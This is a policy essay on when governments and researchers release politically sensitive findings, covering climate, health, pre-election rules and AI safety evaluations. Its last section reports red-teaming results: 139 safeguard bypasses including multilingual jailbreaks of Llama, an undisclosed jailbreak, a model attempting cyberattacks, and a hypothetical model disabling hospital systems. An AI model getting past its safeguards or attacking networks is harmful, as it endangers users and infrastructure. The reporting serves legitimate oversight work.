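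Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under a law that requires groups advising federal agencies to work openly. On 17 September, the day the Academies published, Judge William Young refused to stop the EPA from considering the Energy Department's report. But he rejected the department's claim that its authors had only reviewed the literature and were therefore exempt from the law. Wright had disbanded the report's working group two weeks earlier. The Justice Department later stopped contesting the campaign groups' claim, and Young ordered the release of the working group's records, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*.

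On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the group had not been exempt. Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law. His ruling concerned how the group had worked and did not assess whether its science was right.

The EPA had dropped the scientific argument by the time it repealed the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026. The final rule relies on legal claims, such as that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects. The agency said it was not relying on the Energy Department's report "for any aspect of this final action" (quoted in Waldman, 2026, *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback*). It also set aside the Academies' report, saying that the repeal was a matter of interpreting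 the law.

Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, describe the Academies' report as the most powerful scientific objection the EPA received. The *Climate Brief* from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP) suggests that, after such strong opposition and Young's ruling, the agency probably thought its scientific claims would be hard to defend in court. If so, timely evidence helped to change the reasons for the decision but not the decision itself. Nobody can say how much the Academies contributed, because the other scientists' critique and the lawsuit pushed the agency in the same direction.

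The change of reasons may still matter, because opponents have challenged the repeal in court. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 5 October 2026 to suspend the repeal while the case continues, and the lawyers had yet to propose a format for their written arguments. The judges who hear the full case will also decide on a request to add material to the official record. The Academies did not need permission to add their work, because they had published it before the comment period closed. If the judges accept the EPA's legal arguments, however, the strength of the climate science may not affect the result.

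### Climate reports for 2028 or 2029

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a UN body whose volunteer authors assess climate research. Its member governments approve the timetable, and they have not agreed when to publish the three main reports of its seventh assessment. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second ends in 2028. The IPCC published the three main reports of its sixth assessment in 2021 and 2022, in time for the first stocktake in 2023.

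At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments narrowed the choice to four timetables. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
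| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and officials examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Even the fastest timetable would deliver only the physical science report by then, so the dispute is over whether the other two reports should be ready for the political negotiations at the end of the year. Both would be ready under options 1 and 4, one under option 2 and neither under option 3.

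The European Union, dozens of other governments and groups representing small island states and the least developed countries want the IPCC's reports in 2028, so that that year's global stocktake can use recent science. Saudi Arabia, China and India are among those that prefer 2029, according to EconoTimes' *EU Presses for IPCC Reports Before 2028 Global Stocktake* (2026), which cites Agence France-Presse. Supporters of a later date say that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline would leave them less than three years, and that fitting the reports to the stocktake politicises science.

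The authors should answer the complaint that haste would harm the quality of the work, since they know how long drafting and review take. The least developed countries themselves want the earlier date, which weakens some governments' argument that researchers from poorer countries would find it hardest to take part in a hurried process.

The complaint about politics applies equally to both sides. If the reports come out in 2029, negotiators will have to rely on assessments that are six or seven years old, which would suit any government that wants less pressure to cut emissions. Saudi Arabia, a large oil exporter, has an obvious interest in that result, but that does not prove that a 2028 timetable is realistic.

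The dispute also shows a weakness in release calendars. The governments choosing the dates can already guess the reports' broad conclusions, and the reports will embarrass or help them. Unlike Britain's chief statisticians, the IPCC's authors must wait for governments to agree.

Governments met again online in early December and approved a budget for 2027, so work can continue, but they put off the decision on dates, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The October meeting had been the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the budget and the timetable. Each postponement makes 2028 harder to achieve, so governments that want 2029 have less reason to compromise.

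### British research that came out late

Governments can also control when finished research is published. In 2016 Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal court judge, published *Missing Evidence*, the report of his inquiry into research that the British government had commissioned but not published promptly. Sense about Science, a charity that campaigns for the open use of evidence, had asked him to carry out the inquiry, and he was one of its trustees.

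Sedley found that the government spent about £2.5 billion a year on research for policy but did not know how many studies it had commissioned or which it had published. Only 4 of 24 departments kept a database of such work. He found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, but they had often delayed it for political reasons, according to Times Higher Education's *Publish research promptly, not when it suits you, ministers told* (2016). UKAuthority's *wanted a government research wiki* reported that findings that supported ministers' views were more likely to come out quickly and with publicity. It gave studies of food banks and of other countries' drug laws as examples of research treated less favourably. The food bank researchers delivered their report in 2013, and the government published it in February 2014. The department responsible said the report had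 been going through review and quality checks.

Outsiders could not easily test that explanation, because careful checking, lost paperwork and a minister's wish to avoid a bad headline all produce a late report and look the same from outside. In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, an article for the Institute for Government, Rutter argued that the inquiry mainly showed poor record-keeping, but also that some inconvenient studies were held back. Sedley's examples cannot establish how common deliberate delay was, because a department that cannot list its studies cannot report how long each was held before publication.

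The most useful remedy was a central database of commissioned research, which Sedley called for (Foster, 2016, *Departments urged to be more transparent on policy advice*). If it recorded when each study was finished, anyone could see whether unwelcome results took longer to be published than welcome ones. In a Lords debate a year later, Lord Young of Cookham, answering for the government, stressed that Sedley had found delay, not suppression (Parallel Parliament, 2017, *Government-commissioned Research Debate*). He also quoted the chief medical officer, who thought that delay was no longer a major problem in medical research. But a study published six months late is as little use as a suppressed one to people who had to vote or legislate in the meantime.

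### Iraqi deaths, four days before an election

*Mortality before and after the 2003 invasion of Iraq*, by Les Roberts and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal *The Lancet* on 29 October 2004, four days before the US presidential election. Roberts told the Associated Press that he had submitted the paper on 30 September on condition that it appear before the vote. He had opposed the war, but said he was not trying to influence the result. He wanted both candidates to promise to protect Iraqi civilians.

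The researchers had visited 33 places in Iraq that September, interviewed about 30 households in each and compared deaths before and after the invasion. They estimated that about 98,000 more people had died than would have died otherwise, with a 95% confidence interval from 8,000 to 194,000. They left Falluja out of this estimate because so many people had died there that one neighbourhood would have distorted the national figure.

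Critics objected to the width of the interval, and one compared the estimate to a dartboard. The comparison was unfair because figures near the middle of such an interval fit the data much better than figures near the ends. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 51,000 and 145,000. But the survey was small and the estimate imprecise. A much larger UN-backed survey, also carried out in 2004, put deaths caused directly by the war at about 24,000. The larger survey covered a shorter period and did not count indirect deaths, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap gave readers a good reason to be cautious.

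None of these strengths and weaknesses depended on the date. The paper came out less than six weeks after the last interviews, so the team had not saved up an old result for the end of the campaign. People were still dying in Iraq, which gave the journal a good reason to hurry. The same paper with no mention of the election would have been easy to defend as a prompt release. By making the date a condition, Roberts gave critics evidence of a motive they would otherwise have had to guess.

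The date did not serve his stated purpose well either. With four days left, the candidates had little time to make promises and other researchers had almost none to check the figures. A video message from Osama bin Laden, broadcast on the same day, dominated the American news, and US newspapers gave the study little space. There is no sign that the study affected the vote. The timing became harder to treat as incidental when a team with some of the same members published a second, much higher estimate in October 2006, four weeks before congressional elections.

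### Vaccine results, six days after one

In 2020 scientists and regulators worried that a Covid-19 vaccine might be approved before the 3 November election because President Trump wanted it to be. On 6 October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance advising companies to follow at least half of a trial's participants for two months or more after their last dose before seeking emergency authorisation. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job".

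The FDA had a medical reason for the rule, since serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. But the rule made approval before the election practically impossible. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July and gave the two doses three weeks apart, so they could not meet the requirement until mid-November. The officials who wrote it so close to an election were bound to attract suspicion. In their favour, they settled the rule before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and they applied it to every company.

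Pfizer announced on 9 November, six days after the vote, that its vaccine was more than 90% effective. Trump accused the company and the FDA of holding back the news to hurt him. Pfizer denied it and said the science had determined the date.

The company's account shows why the suspicion lasted. Its trial plan included a first look at the results once 32 participants had caught Covid-19. William Gruber, a senior Pfizer scientist, told the health news site STAT that the companies had decided in late October to drop this early look, after discussions with the FDA. During those discussions, their laboratory stopped confirming cases and stored the samples. It resumed testing on 4 November, the day after the election, and by the time of the announcement there were 94 cases.

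An early look would almost certainly have shown that the vaccine worked. The final analysis put its effectiveness at 95%, so probably only one or two of the first 32 cases would have been among vaccinated people. Under the plan, up to six would have counted as a success. But the estimate would have been much less precise. With two vaccinated people among the 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 74% to 99%, compared with about 90% to 98% in the final analysis of 170 cases. That was a good scientific reason to wait for more cases, but it doesn't explain why the laboratory had to stop testing in the meantime.

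The wait probably did little harm to public health. Pfizer could not apply for authorisation until it had the two months of safety data, which it expected in the third week of November, so an announcement in October would not have brought vaccinations forward. It might have affected how people voted, and it might have lowered their trust in the vaccine, as an approval just before the election did in the experiment by Bokemper and colleagues.

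The accusation returned in March 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the drug company GSK had told federal prosecutors about remarks by Philip Dormitzer, a vaccine scientist who had moved there from Pfizer. In May, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, relayed GSK's claim that Dormitzer had said senior Pfizer researchers deliberately slowed the testing so that it would not finish before the election. Dormitzer denied that he and his colleagues had delayed anything, and so did Pfizer. The claim is second-hand and came from a competitor that was suing Pfizer over vaccine patents. The pause in testing did happen, but the public evidence does not show whether anyone involved had the election in mind.

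Pfizer published its trial plan in September 2020, before it had any results. Without the plan, outsiders would not have known to ask why the company skipped an analysis. The plan did not show when the 32nd case occurred or why testing stopped, but a dated log kept by someone outside the company could have recorded both at the time.

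## Official reports and warnings during election campaigns

No law determined whether Pfizer announced its results before or after the vote. Government bodies usually have more instructions to follow, but these differ between countries. British officials hold back most unscheduled releases until the polls close, while officials in Australia and New Zealand must publish a report on the public finances before each general election. When unexpected news threatened to affect the 2016 US election, officials relied on custom and their own judgement, whereas in Canada a panel makes such decisions.

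### British pre-election guidance

The UK Government's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) applied from 25 May 2024 until the election on 4 July. It covered civil servants and the staff of other public bodies, so it applied to staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. The rules were meant to keep officials from helping a party or competing with candidates for the public's attention.

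During a campaign, publishers release regular statistics as usual if they have already announced the exact day. If they have announced only a week or a month, they must wait until after the election. They may release unscheduled statistics only in exceptional circumstances and with the National Statistician's approval. The same principles apply to social research and other government analysis, so they would probably cover a safety evaluation. A fixed weekly publication day might not satisfy these principles, because the institute would have announced the day but not the report.

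Departments may still issue reports they have a duty to publish, routine health and safety advice, and emergency messages. They may also launch a public consultation for exceptional reasons, such as protecting public health. A public body decides individual cases in consultation with the department that sponsors it. In the invented case, that would be the department of the minister standing for re-election.

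The restrictions on ministers rest on convention, and a government that ignores them faces no explicit penalty, according to the Institute for Government's *Restrictions on government activity during an election campaign*. During the 2017 campaign, government-funded academics refused to comment on their own independent research because they wrongly thought pre-election guidance applied to them, as Smith reports in *Pre-election guidance issued as restrictions on officials come into force*. The government clarified the point in 2018. Under the UK Government's *May 2026 Elections* (2026), which covered local and devolved elections, public bodies should not add restrictions of their own. Ministers thinking of postponing an announcement must also consider whether the delay could influence the result.

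### The ClientEarth ruling

In 2017 the British government asked a court to let it delay an air-quality plan because of two elections. In November 2016 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, had won a ruling that the existing plan did not do enough to reduce nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant mostly from vehicle exhausts. Mr Justice Garnham had ordered the government to publish a new draft by 24 April 2017, a date the government had suggested.

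The government first asked to postpone its draft air quality plan until 9 May, after the local elections on 4 May. After the prime minister called a general election for 8 June, the government asked for 30 June instead. It also wanted to move the final plan from 31 July to 15 September. The draft was ready, but the government's lawyer said publishing it would be like dropping a "controversial bomb" into the elections, according to the Solicitors Journal's *High Court rejects government bid to delay air quality plan*.

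In the High Court's *ClientEarth v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2017), Mr Justice Garnham accepted the government's arguments that publication might influence some voters and distract others, that officials could not publicise the consultation properly, and that the next government would have slightly less freedom. But he thought each effect would be modest, and he warned against underestimating voters' ability to consider two issues. He ruled that the pre-election convention is not law, that a litigant cannot invoke it at will, and that it normally gives way to a legal duty or a court order.

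Garnham called public health "the crux of the case". The government's own analysis linked nitrogen dioxide to 23,500 deaths a year, more than 64 a day. Sue Gray, a senior Cabinet Office official, argued that the guidance's exception for public health was meant for unexpected emergencies, such as contaminated food. Garnham saw no reason to exclude long-known dangers, as long as they were real and continuing. He also rejected the claim that delaying the plan would not delay action, because the government had to publish and consult on measures before carrying them out.

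He did allow a delay until after the local elections, because councils would have to respond to the draft, new councillors needed time to take up their posts, and the date of the final plan would not change. The government published the draft on 5 May and the final plan on 26 July.

The figure of 64 deaths a day measures the harm from the pollution, not from the delay. Publishing the plan seven weeks earlier would have prevented only some of those deaths, and only once its measures took effect. The ruling also depended on a court order and a continuing breach of the law, so it does not oblige every public body to publish health findings during a campaign. An AI institute with no legal duty to publish would have a weaker case, but it could cite Garnham's reasoning if officials argued that the health exception covers only sudden emergencies.

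Garnham noted that nobody could criticise the minister for starting the consultation during the campaign, because the court had chosen the date. A release calendar similarly protects a publisher from criticism over timing.

### Compulsory reports in Australia and New Zealand

An Australian general election formally begins when the authorities issue writs, the official orders to hold it. Under the *Charter of Budget Honesty Act 1998*, the heads of the Treasury and the Department of Finance, both civil servants, then have ten days to publish a joint report on the economy and the public finances. Each signs a statement that the report reflects the best professional judgement of the department's officers. Ministers have two days to tell the department heads about any important decision the heads could not be expected to know about.

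The Australian Treasury's *Pre-election Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2025) records that the writs for the 2025 election were issued on 31 March. The two departments responsible for the report published it on 7 April, and Australia voted on 3 May.

In an ordinary budget report, the Treasurer, a politician, may omit information that is commercially confidential or could harm national security. In the pre-election report, the two civil servants decide what to omit on those grounds. They can also estimate the cost of the parties' promises, and if they lack the time or information to do so, they must tell the public before polling day. The opposition leader's requests for estimates reach them only if the prime minister agrees to pass them on.

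Prime Minister John Howard's government had a political motive for introducing this law, as Ghazarian explains in *What is PEFO?* Howard had accused the previous Labor government of leaving a "black hole" in the budget, and his government expected the law to strengthen its claim to be the better economic manager. The law nevertheless bound Howard's own government and later governments of both parties.

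New Zealand has a similar rule, but there the Treasury prepares the report and the finance minister arranges its publication. The *Public Finance Act 1989* requires the report to be published between 35 and 25 working days before polling day. Until July 2026, the limits were 30 and 20 working days. *Making the PREFU more useful* (2023), a post on the economics blog Croaking Cassandra, had argued for publishing the report a week or two earlier to better inform the election debate. In the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), the finance minister, Nicola Willis, said the change would give voters more time to weigh their choices.

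New Zealand's ministers may leave out information that would damage security, the economy or the government's position in a negotiation, but only if they have no other reasonable way to avoid the damage. They must sign a statement accepting responsibility for the omissions. Since July 2026, the Treasury has also had to give a reason when it withholds its estimate of what a known risk could cost.

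The Treasury published its first report under the new timetable on 29 September 2026, 39 days before the election. It cut the forecast deficit for the financial year from NZ$11.4 billion to NZ$6.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand government forecasts stronger economy, smaller deficits* (2026). This was good news for the government, and Willis announced it herself. The timetable would also have applied to a worse forecast, but a minister whose party was campaigning for re-election could still present the figures in the best light.

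This approach suits public finances because a government always has a budget to report on, but an AI institute may have no new finding when a campaign begins. A similar law could require the institute to list every evaluation it had finished by that date, or state that there were none, and to explain any omissions. Voters would then not have to guess why it had published nothing.

### The Comey letter

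A criminal investigation, unlike a budget report, can produce news at any time. The US Justice Department has long tried to avoid public investigative steps shortly before an election if they could affect the result. People often call this the 60-day rule, but in 2016 no written rule set a number of days. Written instructions did forbid staff from timing investigative steps or criminal charges to influence an election.

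In July 2016 James Comey, the director of the FBI, announced that he would not recommend charges against Hillary Clinton over her use of a private email server. On 28 October, eleven days before the presidential election, he told Congress that the FBI had found more emails that might be relevant. Senior Justice Department officials thought the letter was a mistake but did not order him to withhold it. On 6 November Comey wrote that the new emails had not changed the FBI's conclusion.

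In June 2018 the department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported that Comey's decision to send the letter was a serious error of judgement. Comey had seen a choice between speaking and concealing, and thought concealing would be catastrophic for the FBI. Horowitz answered that saying nothing about an unfinished investigation was normal practice. He found no evidence that political preferences had led Comey to write the letter. But Comey had expected Clinton to win, and had worried that her victory would seem less legitimate if people later learned that the FBI had kept quiet.

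Horowitz also found that the FBI could have acted much sooner. Agents in New York had told senior officials about the emails on 28 September. By the next day the FBI had nearly all the information it used a month later to obtain a search warrant, and Horowitz found its explanations for the delay unpersuasive. The FBI got the warrant on 30 October and reviewed the emails in a week. At that speed, a review that began at the end of September could have finished about a month before the election. The timing of the release was so damaging mainly because the FBI had done little for a month after the emails were found.

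The FBI had also been investigating possible links between Donald Trump's campaign and Russia since July, and had not told the public. It could defend this silence as normal practice, but the same practice made its letter about Clinton harder to defend.

The letter's effect on votes is uncertain. The statistician Nate Silver calculated in 2017 that Clinton's national lead had fallen by about three percentage points in the week after it. He thought the letter might account for as little as one point or as much as three or four. Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, so even Silver's lowest estimate could have changed the result. A committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research was more doubtful, finding that Clinton's support had begun to fall on about 24 or 25 October, before the letter, and that an immediate loss of about two points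 seemed to have faded by election day. National polls are too imprecise to establish or rule out an effect of less than one point in three states.

In his 2018 report, Horowitz recommended that the department consider giving staff guidance on public actions that could affect an election. The department's manual later included a ban on timing actions or statements to affect an election. That ban might not have stopped Comey, who did not say that he wanted to influence the vote. A rule about motive is hard to enforce when an official sincerely believes he has a duty to publish.

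### The warning about Russian interference

In the same campaign, the Obama administration was slow to tell voters about a Russian operation. In July 2016 WikiLeaks published emails that Russian intelligence officers had stolen from the Democratic National Committee. Administration officials soon had strong evidence that Russia's leaders were behind the operation, but they did not publicly accuse the Russian government until 7 October, a month before the election.

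In a 2020 report, the Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee explained why the Obama administration had hesitated to warn the public about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Officials feared that a warning would look like an attempt to help Clinton, especially since Trump was already saying that the election would be rigged. They also feared that it would undermine confidence in the vote, which was one of Russia's aims. The intelligence agencies needed time to agree on who was responsible, and officials worried about provoking Russia into something worse, such as attacking voting systems.

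The administration tried to appear less partisan by asking congressional leaders from both parties to issue a joint statement. The leaders sent a letter to state election officials in late September, but it did not mention Russia. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that many officials also expected Clinton to win, which made the matter seem less urgent.

Few people noticed the warning when it came. On the same afternoon, the Washington Post published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women, and WikiLeaks began releasing emails stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman. An earlier warning would have given officials time to repeat it. The FBI did not sign the statement. CNBC reported that Comey had thought it was too close to the election to issue it, but three weeks later he sent his letter about Clinton's emails.

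The fear of looking partisan was reasonable, but the warning would look more political the closer it came to the vote. The Senate committee recommended that the government tell the public about such operations as soon as possible, even if its information is incomplete. By 2024 American agencies had a procedure for these announcements and were much faster. On 24 October that year, a video circulated that seemed to show an election worker in Pennsylvania destroying ballots for Trump. The next day the agencies told the public that the video was fake and that Russians had made it.

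### Canada's panel

In 2019 Canada adopted the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol to settle before an election who would issue such a warning. The protocol gave the decision to five senior civil servants: the country's top civil servant, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the heads of the departments of justice, public safety and foreign affairs. They would make an announcement during a campaign only if they agreed that one or more incidents threatened Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election.

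The panel considers how much an incident could affect the fairness or credibility of the election, and how confident officials are in their information. The threshold for an announcement is high because announcing an incident could spread a false story further or influence the vote. According to a review of the 2019 election in the Government of Canada's *Findings and recommendations*, some critics believed that any announcement would do more harm than good. Others wanted former judges or political leaders on the panel instead of civil servants. The reviewer recommended keeping the same members, the high threshold and decisions by consensus. Requiring consensus guards against hasty warnings, but it also allows one doubtful member to block a warning.

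The panel made no announcement in 2019 or 2021. During the 2021 campaign, false claims spread on the Chinese messaging service WeChat about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative candidate near Vancouver who had proposed a register of foreign agents. Officials could not establish that the Chinese government was behind the claims, and the panel did not think they endangered the national election. Chiu lost his seat. The government published an independent review of the panel's work in February 2023, 17 months after the vote. By then newspapers had begun to report leaked intelligence about Chinese interference.

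The dispute led to a public inquiry under the judge Marie-Josée Hogue. She concluded that foreign interference had not changed which party won in 2019 or 2021, but that the false claims might have affected the result in Chiu's district. In her final report, in January 2025, she criticised the government for communicating poorly and revealing too little about foreign interference. Chiu's case shows that a national threshold can miss an operation that matters a great deal to voters in one district but doesn't endanger the election as a whole.

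In 2025 officials did more before the threshold was reached. Members of the panel held 17 meetings and briefings between January 2024 and March 2025, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca. During the campaign, the task force that monitors threats for the panel regularly briefed journalists, telling them about a WeChat operation focused on Prime Minister Mark Carney and another operation against Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate. The panel again made no formal announcement. In October the government published two reports, which found that foreign actors had attempted to interfere but that Canadians had voted freely and fairly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Instances of foreign election interference observed but didn't impact 2025 vote* (2025).

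Canada has since replaced the protocol. According to the Government of Canada's *Keeping Canada’s Election Free and Fair*, the new panel has a sixth member from outside government and must publish a report after every federal election. The panel tells the prime minister and the other party leaders before it makes an announcement, but they do not decide whether to make it. The other five members are still civil servants who work for the government of the day, so adding one outsider only partly answers the complaint about independence.

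### How the rules compare

| Rule or case | Who decides | When the public is told | Set beforehand? | Is silence explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The public body, with its department | On a date already announced, or in exceptional circumstances | Yes, mostly by convention | No general duty to explain |
| Australia | Two senior civil servants | Always, within ten days of the writs | Yes, by law | They must say if they cannot cost a party's promise |
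| New Zealand | The finance minister publishes the Treasury's report | Always, 35 to 25 working days before the vote | Yes, by law | Ministers sign for omissions |
| Comey letter | The FBI director | No agreed threshold | Only an unwritten practice | Inspector General's report, 19 months after the election |
| Russia warning | The president and senior officials | No agreed threshold | No | Senate report, more than three years later |
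| Canada | A panel of senior officials | When an incident threatens a free and fair election | Yes, by government directive | Yes, in a report after each election |

Rules set beforehand do not guarantee that voters receive useful information, since British and Canadian officials can follow theirs and still say nothing. But without such rules, American officials in 2016 had to invent a procedure while they could see which candidate it would help.

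An explanation after the election comes too late for voters, but it can still discourage officials from hiding a finding for political reasons if they know someone outside their chain of command will examine the decision. The Canadian panel's own report is a weaker deterrent than an independent review because the panel's members are judging their own decisions.

### If an AI incident happened during a campaign

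Suppose the model in the invented case is already on sale, and two weeks before the election it disables the appointment systems of three hospitals. The institute confirms the cause within two days.

The British guidance allows emergency messages to continue, so the institute could publish the facts and tell hospitals how to protect themselves. Garnham's reasoning would support publication if the danger was real and continuing, even if officials had known about the flaw for months. The minister would be expected to leave new regulation until after the election. The original laboratory report would be harder to release, since it had no announced date and nobody had yet been harmed. The institute would need to persuade its department that the circumstances were exceptional.

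The Australian and New Zealand laws do not cover AI, and copying their deadlines would not be enough. In a campaign as long as Australia's in 2025, the ten-day deadline would fall 23 days before the vote. The institute finished its laboratory report 21 days before the election, two days too late. New Zealand's deadline would fall even earlier, at least five weeks before the vote. Neither deadline would cover the hospital incident. A law for AI findings would also need a rule for anything that became ready after the deadline.

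American prosecutors who suspected the maker of a crime might delay public action against it until after the election, particularly if the company had close ties to a candidate. That should not stop a health or security agency from warning hospitals, because the agency can warn about a product without accusing anyone of a crime. If a foreign government seemed to be responsible, officials following the Senate committee's advice would lean towards announcing the attack before they were certain who had ordered it.

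Canada's panel would probably leave the hospital incident to the health and cybersecurity authorities, because it would not threaten the fairness of the election. A fabricated recording of a party leader would be a matter for the panel. The Foreign Interference Commission's *Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* lists deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, as possible incidents. If the recording appeared the night before the vote, the panel would have to judge within hours whether it was fake, how many people believed it and whether a denial would spread it further. A recording about a single local candidate might still fall below the threshold, as the claims about Chiu did, although officials could now warn the candidate and brief the press without a formal announcement.

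## Government AI evaluations and expert panels

The hospital example assumes that officials would let the institute publish once they agreed the rules allowed it. In two American cases, government testers published little even though no election rule stopped them.

### The 2024 red-teaming exercise

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days red-teaming AI systems, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's technical standards agency, ran the event with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several systems. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about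 joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

The participants wrote a report, but NIST never published it. In August 2025, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The Decoder reports that NIST and the Commerce Department, which oversees it, declined to comment. One participant told readers to "draw your own conclusions" in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), pointing out that it was January 2025 at the time.

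WIRED's sources were anonymous, and no written order has emerged. NIST may also have had a less political reason to withhold the report, since participants had found some categories in its own risk framework too vague to use, and the agency might not have wanted to publicise that under any president. If the sources are right, though, NIST's staff or their superiors withheld the report without being asked, because they guessed the new administration would dislike it. A law against political interference would not prevent that. A public promise to publish, made before the exercise, would at least have forced someone to explain why the report had not appeared.

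Safety could have justified a shorter delay, of some weeks or months, in releasing the 139 methods. Some of them may have worked on products already in use, and company representatives at the event could have started on repairs immediately. But this was not a reason to permanently hide that Llama's safeguards were weaker in some languages.

It is unclear what publishing the report would have changed. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for the same kind of testing, so federal policy moved in that direction without the report. Other testers probably lost the most, because they could have repeated the attacks on newer models.

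### What the American centre published

The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Observers expected CAISI to shift from safety towards speeding up AI, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

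CAISI's best-known public evaluations were of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and that their censorship and security flaws posed risks to users. That November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American ones. The following spring it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models.

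The centre did much more testing than this. CAISI says that by 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. Most of the results never became public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but NIST's list of the centre's work appears to include no full evaluation of an American model from the year after the renaming.

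The public record was therefore lopsided before anyone told the centre to stop. Each finding about a Chinese model may have been correct, but Americans heard about the weaknesses of Chinese products from their government and about the weaknesses of American products mostly from the companies selling them.

### The June 2026 order and the pause

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share these assessments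 with developers and researchers.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Officials worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share the results within government. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

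During the pause, the government restricted two AI products because of a finding it did not publish. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to a letter from five Democratic U.S. senators (2026), the government cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards). The government removed the last restrictions on 30 June, after negotiating privately with Anthropic.

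CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Publishing the jailbreak could have helped attackers, but a short statement of what the model had done, and how reliably, would probably have been safe and could have helped customers judge whether the shutdown was reasonable.

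### What members of Congress asked for

Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, was the first senator to object publicly. In a letter dated 26 June, Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA should deal with serious threats to national security, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open results helped other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd also praised the administration's security efforts, so it could not easily dismiss his letter as an attack by the president's opponents.

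The five Democrats wrote on 3 August about the rules for restricting models and did not mention the halted reports. They asked what standards the government used, which agencies were responsible and whether independent experts could take part in its testing.

Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that recent assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although CAISI was supposed to publish such findings where appropriate under the AI Action Plan.

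### Reports on Chinese models continued

As Khanna's complaint implies, the centre had not stopped publishing entirely. On 17 July it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) states that it finished the work on 8 July, nine days earlier. Few publishers in this field give both a completion date and a release date.

A joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute followed on 23 July. Moonshot had launched its Kimi K3 model a week earlier and planned to release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. Anyone with the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, so the report came out just before a decision Moonshot could not reverse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The model completed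 a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

The timing gave companies a few days to prepare for a model that could break into small, poorly defended networks. The timing does not seem to have changed Moonshot's plans, because Khanna dates the model's release to late July.

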